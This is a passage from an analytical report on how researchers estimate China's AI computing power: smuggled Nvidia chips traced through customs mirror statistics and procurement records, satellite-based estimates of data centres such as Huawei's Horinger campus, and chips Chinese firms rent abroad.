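Grunewald and Fist propose checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal travels. The chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody could copy to another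 machine.

Regular checks of this kind would be much harder to fool than a visit, and would show which chips had gone missing and who had sold them. Estimators could then count missing chips and rely less on a guessed detection rate. In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to require location checks on restricted chips within six months.

Even then, a missing reply wouldn't prove that a chip was in China, because the chip might be broken, switched off or in storage. Chips already smuggled would be the hardest to count, because adding the feature to them would take a firmware update that their owners have good reason not to install.

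## What customs and procurement records show

Estimates based on prosecutions have to start from smugglers who were caught. Customs statistics can also include shipments by those who weren't, because a smuggled server normally goes through customs at both ends with some kind of paperwork. But most countries' published trade figures don't list AI chips separately.

### Why trade codes can't pick out an AI server

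Almost every country sorts traded goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes kept by the World Customs Organization. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add more. Heading 8471 covers "automatic data processing machines", or computers. Most servers come under 8471.50, the code for processing units, but so does an ordinary desktop computer without a keyboard and screen, though a server with eight H100s may cost several hundred times as much. Nvidia's chips can also cross a border on circuit boards, under a code for computer parts (8473.30), or as bare processors (8542.31).

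These categories are enormous. China exported more than $138 billion worth of computers and parts in the first half of 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Global AI boom sees China’s chip exports nearly double in first half*). The chip category is no more specific, and the average chip that China exports is worth about a dollar (James, 2026, *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*).

Grouping several codes as "AI-related" doesn't help much. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compiled one such series, which shows about $24 billion of imports worldwide in January 2022 alone, before the H100 existed. That is more than twice what Nvidia's whole data-centre business had taken in over the previous twelve months. According to World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade flows, its own "AI-related" group includes all chips, computers and parts. The site also counts Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's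 chips are made, in an aggregate called "Other Asia, nes".

The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that trade statistics also track the movement of goods, regardless of which company sells them. An Nvidia server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia therefore never appears in American export figures.

### The gap between China's figures and Malaysia's

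Researchers can get around the vague codes by comparing two countries' records of the same trade, a method known as mirror statistics. Whatever Malaysia exports to China should also appear in China's imports from Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

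Smuggling could easily produce a gap like this. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, but the buyer in China has much less to hide. The Straits Times reports that the 72 servers Malaysia seized in June 2026 had been declared as "computer components", and Fortune reports that the 30 seized in October had been declared as "electric components". If those shipments had got through, China might have recorded them as servers and Malaysia as something else.

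But mirror statistics rarely match even for honest trade, and simple arithmetic can test some of the usual reasons. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these imports averaged only about $160 million a month. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of the goods and exporters don't, but even if that added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion. Neither effect comes close to explaining the $3.2 billion gap.

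The origin rules are a bigger problem. China normally credits an import to the country where the goods were made, even if they arrived from somewhere else. If a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even though nobody has broken the law. The same rule complicates the smuggling explanation, because a server built in Taiwan and sent through Kuala Lumpur should count as Taiwanese in China's figures. It would be part of the $3.8 billion only if the importer declared it as Malaysian.

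Re-exports can also cause gaps, because countries generally leave goods in transit out of their export statistics. The servers seized in October were passing through the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, in transit between two Asian countries. Transit would be an innocent explanation for a gap involving ordinary servers, but not restricted ones.

Origin rules or lawful transit could explain the totals, which also don't show what was inside the servers. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence supports little more than that. Shipment records from both countries would be more conclusive because they could show whether the same crates left Malaysia under a different name.

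If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case. It would represent 64,000 if the servers held only H100s at $50,000 each, the price in the smuggler's order for 2,400 chips. These figures are between a tenth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Adding the gap to that estimate could count some servers twice, because the gap may include servers from known cases. The gap is still useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the press investigations behind the other estimates.

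Malaysia's own records may not improve quickly. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). In November 2026 a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the trade minister asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips into Malaysia, because his officials lacked proper records of them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

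### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported the figures after the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim noticed them. Exports rose to $2.74 billion in April. The site later described the shipments as GPUs in *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, although the official category was computers.

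Most of the increase was probably AI hardware, because it is hard to think of another reason for Malaysia's spending on Taiwanese computers to reach 550 times what it had been two years before. It is much less clear where the hardware went. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) described Malaysia as both a growing hub for data centres and a suspected route for Nvidia chips to China. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, since the AI Diffusion Rule was due to limit Malaysia's imports from May.

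Malaysia received about $5.7 billion of these computers in January, March and April 2025 alone, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two full years. Even if all those servers had come from Taiwan, a large part of the surge must have stayed in Malaysia, gone to other countries or entered China under another label. Hardware that stayed in Malaysia could also be serving Chinese customers, which customs records would not show.

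### From dollars to national shares

Epoch AI has also used trade data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026 and described on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. It needs the production estimates because Huawei chips made and installed in China never cross a border. By these estimates, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

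Analysts convert the dollar values in customs records into chip counts by dividing by a price per chip, as they do with Nvidia's revenue, but with more unknowns. They have to judge how much of the trade under a given code is AI hardware, what a server costs per chip, and how powerful the chips are.

Dividing the value of imports by an average price per chip can give a badly wrong count. The US imported $143.2 billion worth of "computer processing units" in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). At roughly $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, that would buy 4.6 million AI chips, more than three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide in all of 2026. But some of the imports were ordinary servers, and some would have held AI chips from other companies, such as Google. The newest Nvidia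 systems also cost more per chip.

National shares are more reliable than counts in one respect. If an analyst uses a price that is 20% too low for every country, the percentages don't change. But a common price works worst for China, because export controls gave it a different mix of chips. At $12,000 each, H20s cost about $80,000 per H100e, compared with roughly $18,000 for the servers in the Supermicro case. A million dollars of Chinese imports could therefore contain 12 H100e or 56, depending on the chips.

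Smuggling could also distort the shares, since a chip that leaves Malaysia under a false label still appears to be there. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. If the customs data missed all of them, China's true share would be about 15% instead of 10%. The error is probably smaller, because China's own import records include at least some smuggled servers.

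### Records that name the chip

Individual documents can be far more precise than trade totals. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). Companies without credentials sold the chips, worth $1.7 million in total or about $30,000 each, bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars. C4ADS found that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

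In the same report, C4ADS used records of individual shipments to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an earlier investigation of routes through Vietnam and Malaysia, used the same kind of records. These records can include a description of the goods, which avoids the problem of broad codes only if the exporter describes the goods honestly.

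The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one server with eight chips, so all 50 may have held only about 430 chips. Together with the university purchases, these chips come to less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling, even if every chip was a Blackwell.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that a document explicitly named. That is surely right, since the count misses any purchase listed without a model number, and private companies usually don't have to publish their purchases. The records can't show how large the undercount is, so the report is very weak evidence of how many restricted chips there are, though it is good evidence of who buys them and how.

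Loan records are another possible source. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), documents filed in China list a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence. Both could be true if someone moved the rack afterwards. The loan is oddly large, however. At $50,000 per chip, the rack would cost $3.6 million, so either the borrower offered other security too or the rack cost far more than that. A lender has good reason to check that its security exists, but the filing alone doesn't prove that anyone did.

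### The Xinjiang plans

The largest figure from Chinese documents is easy to misuse because it counts chips that developers planned to buy. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centres in western China, mostly in Xinjiang. The developers wanted more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy, including H100s and H200s. Those chips would provide at least as much computing power as all the chips that CNAS estimated smugglers had moved in 2024.

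But wanting chips is a long way from having them, and documents from different stages of a project are evidence of different things:

| Stage | Typical document | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Local government's approval of a project | The developer never finds the money or the chips |
| Tender | Buyer's invitation to bid | Nobody can supply the chips, or the buyer cancels |
| Award | Notice naming the winner and the price | The winner delivers late, sends other chips or sends none |
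| Delivery | Acceptance record or invoice | An analyst has already counted the chips in another source |

Most of the 115,000 chips were at the first stage. A developer may also have reason to exaggerate, since an ambitious plan can help win cheap land, electricity or investment. Two Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they thought there were about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all of China, and people familiar with US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 to one set of projects. The 115,000 figure is best read as a measure of demand. Satellite images can show whether anyone built the halls, but not which chips are inside.

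Tenders can also be for computing services instead of hardware. The winner might then use chips it already owns, or chips in another province, so adding the tender to a count of purchases could count the same chips twice.

### Shrinking access to Chinese records

Foreign researchers can see less of this material than they could a few years ago. From late 2022, the Chinese financial data company Wind cut some overseas customers off from company registration data, and the business-records service Qichacha stopped serving users outside mainland China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Beijing had tightened access partly because American think tanks were using open Chinese sources, including procurement notices, to write about China's military and technology.

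C4ADS's work shows that researchers can still get some of the records, but losing access to the rest makes it hard to compare one year with another. If researchers find fewer restricted chips in tenders next year, buyers may have stopped ordering them, learned to leave out the model number, or moved the notices to a site that foreigners can't open.

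## What satellite images and power use reveal

A buyer that leaves the model number out of a tender still has to house, power and cool the chips. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so analysts can look at the cooling equipment outside a data centre and roughly estimate how much power the machines inside can use. They then use that figure to estimate the number of chips.

### From a building to a number of chips

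Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or social media before looking for it in satellite images, according to the group's *Methodology*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images, at about 30 centimetres per pixel, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

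Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- rows of backup generators along the walls
- a substation, which in China is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out

The next step is to estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of products, using the type of unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers themselves:

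IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is in the formula because lighting and power supplies produce heat too.

The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the errors have been smaller. The model put the capacity of the cooling towers at a Google site in Nebraska at 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. When Epoch AI had only less direct figures for comparison, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI thinks its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

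The model looks slightly more accurate in those tests than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing some of the results. Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can also cause a much larger error. The model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

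To get from power to chips, Epoch AI uses another formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI sets the overhead at 1.74, a figure taken from one of Nvidia's systems. It also has to know which chips a site contains, and images can't show that. Unless the owner has said, Epoch AI assumes the site contains whatever chips the owner was acquiring a few months earlier.

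Even if outsiders could get a data centre's electricity bills, they still couldn't be sure of its capacity. Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, so a site that draws an average of 100 megawatts might have a capacity of anywhere from 125 to 167 megawatts.

### Horinger, building by building

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of how this works in China. The project was never secret, and builders began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

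Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the campus through three zones: West, South and North. The images show that the North zone has similar three-storey buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch AI concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips and left them out. Counting buildings alone would have overestimated the site's computing power.

| Building | Running by | Evidence | IT power added | H100e added |
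|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | 11 June 2025 | Moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | 12 May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | 18 August 2026 | Moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | Official completion notice plus three months | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (forecast) | Building times elsewhere | 135 MW | 37,000 |

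The first three buildings add up to 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e.

A still photograph can show that a fan is moving because the satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments. A turning blade is in a new position each time, so it leaves faint coloured copies of itself in the picture. In March 2026, what looked like water vapour was also visible above Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it until May.

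Moving fans are good evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show how many of its racks are full. The images also give only the latest possible start date. Building 5 was almost complete on 12 May and running on 18 August, so it could have started at any time in between.

### Which parts of the Horinger estimate are assumptions

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses a cooling model to estimate that Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts with every rack full. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76% to get about 217 megawatts. That figure still includes Building 2, which isn't running yet, so its share has to be subtracted.

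The 76% figure is the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Nobody outside Huawei knows whether that rate applies to Huawei's buildings, let alone to one that opened this summer.

The chip types come from sales estimates. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips take four months to get from sale to use, and worked out what Huawei would have had available when each building opened. This gave them about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei rates the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100:

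105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. Huawei documents also mention servers at the site for training and running large models, which supports the idea that much of the campus is for AI. But it probably serves other customers too.

Here is what happens to the total if one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 81,000 |
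| Every rack is full | 107,000 |
| Half the racks are full | 53,000 |
| True IT power is 1.4 times lower | 58,000 |
| True IT power is 1.4 times higher | 113,000 |
| The 910C runs at 60% of an H100, as in DeepSeek's tests | 64,000 |
| The chips are Nvidia Blackwells | 200,000 |

The last row is unlikely at a site that Huawei runs, but it would matter for a data centre belonging to a company that might buy smuggled chips. A data centre can have the same cooling towers whether it holds Blackwells or Ascends, and an analyst who guessed the wrong chip would be off by a factor of about 2.5. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which covers every row except the last.

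Two checks suggest that the central estimate is about right. The 170 megawatts equal 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 that figures from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham imply for Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. The site would also hold only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March, by Epoch AI's count. The second check is weaker because the estimate used the same sales data.

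The estimates can change without any change at the site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, researchers cut their estimate on 6 November from 89,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents, and from 184 to 170 megawatts, although their latest image was from August. Epoch AI calculates the site's $6.4 billion cost by multiplying the power estimate by $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses everywhere, so the cost isn't separate evidence.

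### Why Horinger has 18% of the power but 7% of the compute

The usual comparison is with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e in August. Horinger therefore had 18% of its power:

170 ÷ 946 ≈ 18%

But it had only 7% of its compute:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

This is because Nvidia's chips do more arithmetic with each unit of electricity. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100e and uses about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server. The average chip at Horinger counts as 0.72 H100e and uses 1.5 kilowatts. The Blackwell therefore does about three and a half times the arithmetic on 1.4 times the electricity, which makes it about two and a half times as efficient.

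Empty racks don't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's correction for them reduces Horinger's power and its compute by the same proportion.

Comparing the two countries by data-centre power therefore makes China look closer to the United States than it is, at least in raw arithmetic performance. This distortion may grow, because Epoch AI expects Building 6 to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which is worth only about half an H100 and would use about 1.8 kilowatts. Building 6 would use 60% more power than Building 5 but provide slightly fewer H100e.

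Colossus 2 has also grown. By the end of November, Epoch AI estimated it at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e, so Horinger had about 14% of its power and 5.5% of its compute.

### The dispute over what images can show

Researchers disagree about how much any of this is worth. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to get the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images are still valuable for checking construction and for making broad estimates of capacity. (Its author had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a fully independent judgement of Epoch AI's method.)

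The study's best example is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna also first said that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

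The images of Horinger show when Huawei put up each building, which buildings have heavy cooling and roughly when the fans started. They don't show chip types, and the estimate of 81,000 chips depends on sales data and a regional occupancy rate. Heim and Pilz's objection therefore still applies to that estimate, but not to the construction dates.

They may have been too pessimistic about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is much better than none, though it covers only capacity. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images don't show how fast the fans are turning, and thinks images are poorly suited to tracking a site once it is running.

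Heat-sensing satellites may help with that. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to show heat from roofs and cooling units. The study leaves this for future research, so it is too early to say whether heat images can give a reliable estimate of power use.

### Few Chinese sites in the database

Horinger is also unusual in having been studied at all. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, but only three of the sites were Chinese, according to *AI data centers*. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, describes this as a limit on what researchers can verify from open sources. The count doesn't mean that China has only 3% of the world's AI data centres.

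Part of the reason is that researchers have far fewer public documents for China, although they sometimes find some, such as the notice about Horinger's Building 2. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the permit documents online. These can give the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

Coverage is improving slowly. By early December the database had grown to 99 sites, which held an estimated 46% of global compute (90% interval 30% to 79%). At least four of the sites Epoch AI has examined are in China.

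The evidence for some of these sites is thinner than for Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia that may belong to ByteDance, though Epoch AI calls that speculative. It estimates 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger. But it assumes each building opened three months after its structure was complete. It also mentions no correction for empty racks. If 76% of the racks were in use, as at Horinger, the total would drop to about 93,000 H100e. Much of the apparent difference between the two sites could come from Epoch AI using different methods for each.

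The data that Globaia reproduces list exactly 213,211 H20s at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, though nobody counted those chips either. That would be about a seventh of all the H20s that Nvidia lawfully sold to China, but only about 32,000 H100 equivalents.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's and another Huawei campus, at Wuhu. If all three contain 910Cs and Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, together they hold around two-fifths of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. The rest must be in smaller sites, in large ones the search missed, or in storage.

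Adding up known buildings therefore underestimates China's total computing power, and nobody can tell by how much from the images alone.

### Testing Z.ai's gigawatt

The images are more helpful for checking a specific claim, such as the report that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) also reports that the company runs several clusters of 10,000 chips.

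A gigawatt of IT power is almost six times what Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would power about 660,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly three-quarters of all those Huawei had sold by March. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, the computers might get about 700 megawatts, still enough for more than half of the 910Cs sold. Z.ai could also be using other Chinese chips, but it is still very hard to believe that one developer has filled such a site.

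The clusters suggest a much smaller total. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips needs about 15 megawatts, so even ten such clusters would use only about 15% of a gigawatt.

Researchers have not observed any site in China operating at close to a gigawatt. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States, and the fifth has 636 megawatts. The database could have missed Z.ai's site, but the most likely explanation is that a gigawatt is what the buildings or the grid connection can support, and that most of the site has no chips yet.

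Researchers could use satellite images to test even this weaker version if they knew where the site was. Horinger's four finished AI buildings average about 70 megawatts each, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 14 like them, plus enough cooling equipment for all of them. If the site had only three or four, the claim that Z.ai had finished it would be wrong.

Satellite images could provide a similar test of DeepSeek's schedule. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the company's planned site is in Ulanqab, the same city as VNET's campus, and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. VNET's buildings took one to two years from land clearing to operation. If the schedule is realistic, clearing should be visible by early 2027 at the latest.

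### Could a large site go unnoticed?

All the sites above had a name and at least a rough location. Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large halls can look like other industrial buildings. Clouds can also block the view, and high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so a small research group can't buy a fresh set for all of China.

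Data centers are easier to find in satellite images when researchers know the area. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in, and came across other companies' sites while looking for one of Meta's. Governments also have better satellites and other sources of intelligence, so the American government may know about sites that a think tank misses.

Larger sites are easier to detect. A new gigawatt site needs a very large power supply, probably a dozen or more big buildings, and thousands of workers. Somebody would probably notice the construction, though they might not immediately know what it was for. Detection is less certain at 100 megawatts, roughly the threshold Epoch AI uses for including American sites. Epoch AI uses a lower threshold abroad and acknowledges that it often misses smaller sites, which could add up to a lot of compute.

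A 10-megawatt site would hardly stand out. Many factories use as much power, and a large aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts. According to Epoch AI, 50 megawatts is enough for a small city such as Albany, New York. The Federation of American Scientists focuses its study on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and lack the features that analysts look for.

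Such a site could still train an important model. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e with Ascends at Horinger's efficiency, or about 11,800 with Blackwells. Assuming 35% MFU, the estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3's training run would take about five months on the Ascends and about two on the Blackwells. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed only about 2.5 megawatts.

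A single training run could therefore easily go unnoticed in satellite images, but a whole national fleet would be harder to hide. Ascend chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s need about 210 megawatts, which means either another site bigger than Horinger is now or about 21 sites of 10 megawatts each.

This is a good reason to track chips instead of buildings. Every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories, so a count of sales includes chips in small sites that satellites would miss. Buildings are also a poor measure because China is short of good chips, not electricity or space. It can build halls quickly but can't fill them all with good chips. If the 76% figure for Horinger New Area is right, about a quarter of the racks there are empty.

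The location checks that Grunewald and Fist propose would cover new Nvidia chips, but an American law can't make Huawei add them to its Ascend chips. For Ascends, outsiders have to combine uncertain production estimates with what they can see of the buildings. Neither method shows who is using a chip.

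## Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Who is using a chip matters most when the chip is in another country. A server in Malaysia that trains a model for ByteDance adds to the computing power of Chinese firms, but it never goes through Chinese customs. A satellite image might show the data center and its cooling towers, but it wouldn't show who is renting the servers.

The cloud provider knows more because it signs the contract and sends the bills, but its customer may be a local firm that rents the chips to someone else. The US government doesn't seem to have had complete information either. In August, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

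### How the rentals work

Chinese firms rent advanced chips abroad because they can't buy them through a foreign subsidiary without an American licence. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed one to receive these chips anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed in May that this requirement still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

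BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company from another country could therefore buy the chips, keep them outside China and lawfully rent their computing power to a Chinese customer.

The biggest projects are clusters built mainly for one customer. The main example is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the American company Oracle supplies ByteDance. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented chips.

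Other firms rent through a local provider. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, which could complete Kimi K3's estimated training run in about 20 days at 35% MFU.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding about 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and planned to train a model there and bring it back to China. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

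Rented chips can also be inside China. Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained and Moonshot disputes (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If those servers exist, their chips should be counted with the smuggled ones.

### ChinaTalk's estimate: known projects and a multiplier

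ChinaTalk first gave each overseas project it could identify a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow where somebody has confirmed the number of chips, as with the Chinese company INF Tech, and wide for Johor. It added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tenders and other reports. Then it multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

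The median result is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate for smuggling, because both are estimates of what nobody has seen. Suppose, for illustration, that the known projects came to 700,000 H100e. A multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000, and one of 2 would give 1.4 million. Both totals are well within ChinaTalk's range.

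The largest unknown is the "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk's analyst had heard many stories of Chinese customers pestering neoclouds for computing power, but couldn't find out how many neoclouds had agreed.

It is also unclear how to count chips rented for only part of a year. A firm that rents 12,000 chips for one month has 12,000 chips that month, but averages only 1,000 over the year. This matters little for the big projects, since the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. It could matter a lot for the neoclouds, which may rent out chips for much shorter periods.

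### King's estimate: working down from the world's chips

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits instead. The lower one, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper one, King began with all the AI chips sold worldwide and removed those that Chinese firms couldn't be renting:

| Step | H100e remaining |
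|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies with no cloud business | 16 million |
| Remove chips that American frontier laboratories use | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

Nine million is far too high to be realistic. Chinese firms would have to rent every available chip, leaving none for other customers. The cloud companies would also have very little computing power left for their own products, yet they rent out only part of what they have, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

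Cost is another reason to doubt the figure of 9 million H100e. Tencent's deal works out to $32,000 per H100e over the life of the contract. At that price, that many would cost $288 billion, equal to 240 such deals. ChinaTalk's median would cost $33 billion, equal to about 27 deals, which is a lot but not absurd for China's largest technology companies combined.

King doesn't believe the upper figure either, and thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. The 9 million is more useful as a measure of the market. Chinese firms rent about one in nine of the available chips by ChinaTalk's median, or about one in 13 by King's estimate.

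Even the lower figure could be too high, because press reports often give the planned size of a project, and some of the chips may not have been running when King published the estimate in May.

The two analyses give similar estimates, around a million or a bit less, but they probably rely on many of the same news stories, so they aren't independent.

### Does distance make the chips useless for training?

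ChinaTalk qualifies its estimate by saying that Chinese firms probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as data travels between places. If that were true, a million rented H100e would matter much less.

The distance between Chinese engineers and the chips they rent abroad does little to slow training. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but in a single cluster they are all in the same building or next door. Engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and read the results. Johor, in Malaysia, is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal in optical fibre takes roughly 45 milliseconds to get there and back, a delay that nobody supervising a two-month training run would notice.

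Moving the training data isn't a serious obstacle either. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry the engineers' 80 terabytes in about a week.

Distance matters if a company wants to combine clusters in different countries for one training run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so a full set of updates at two bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending that over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 18 minutes, and an ordinary training run needs an exchange every few seconds. Developers can reduce the problem by exchanging updates less often, but a million H100e spread over a dozen countries is still not equivalent to a single machine, and the same is true of a million H100e spread around China.

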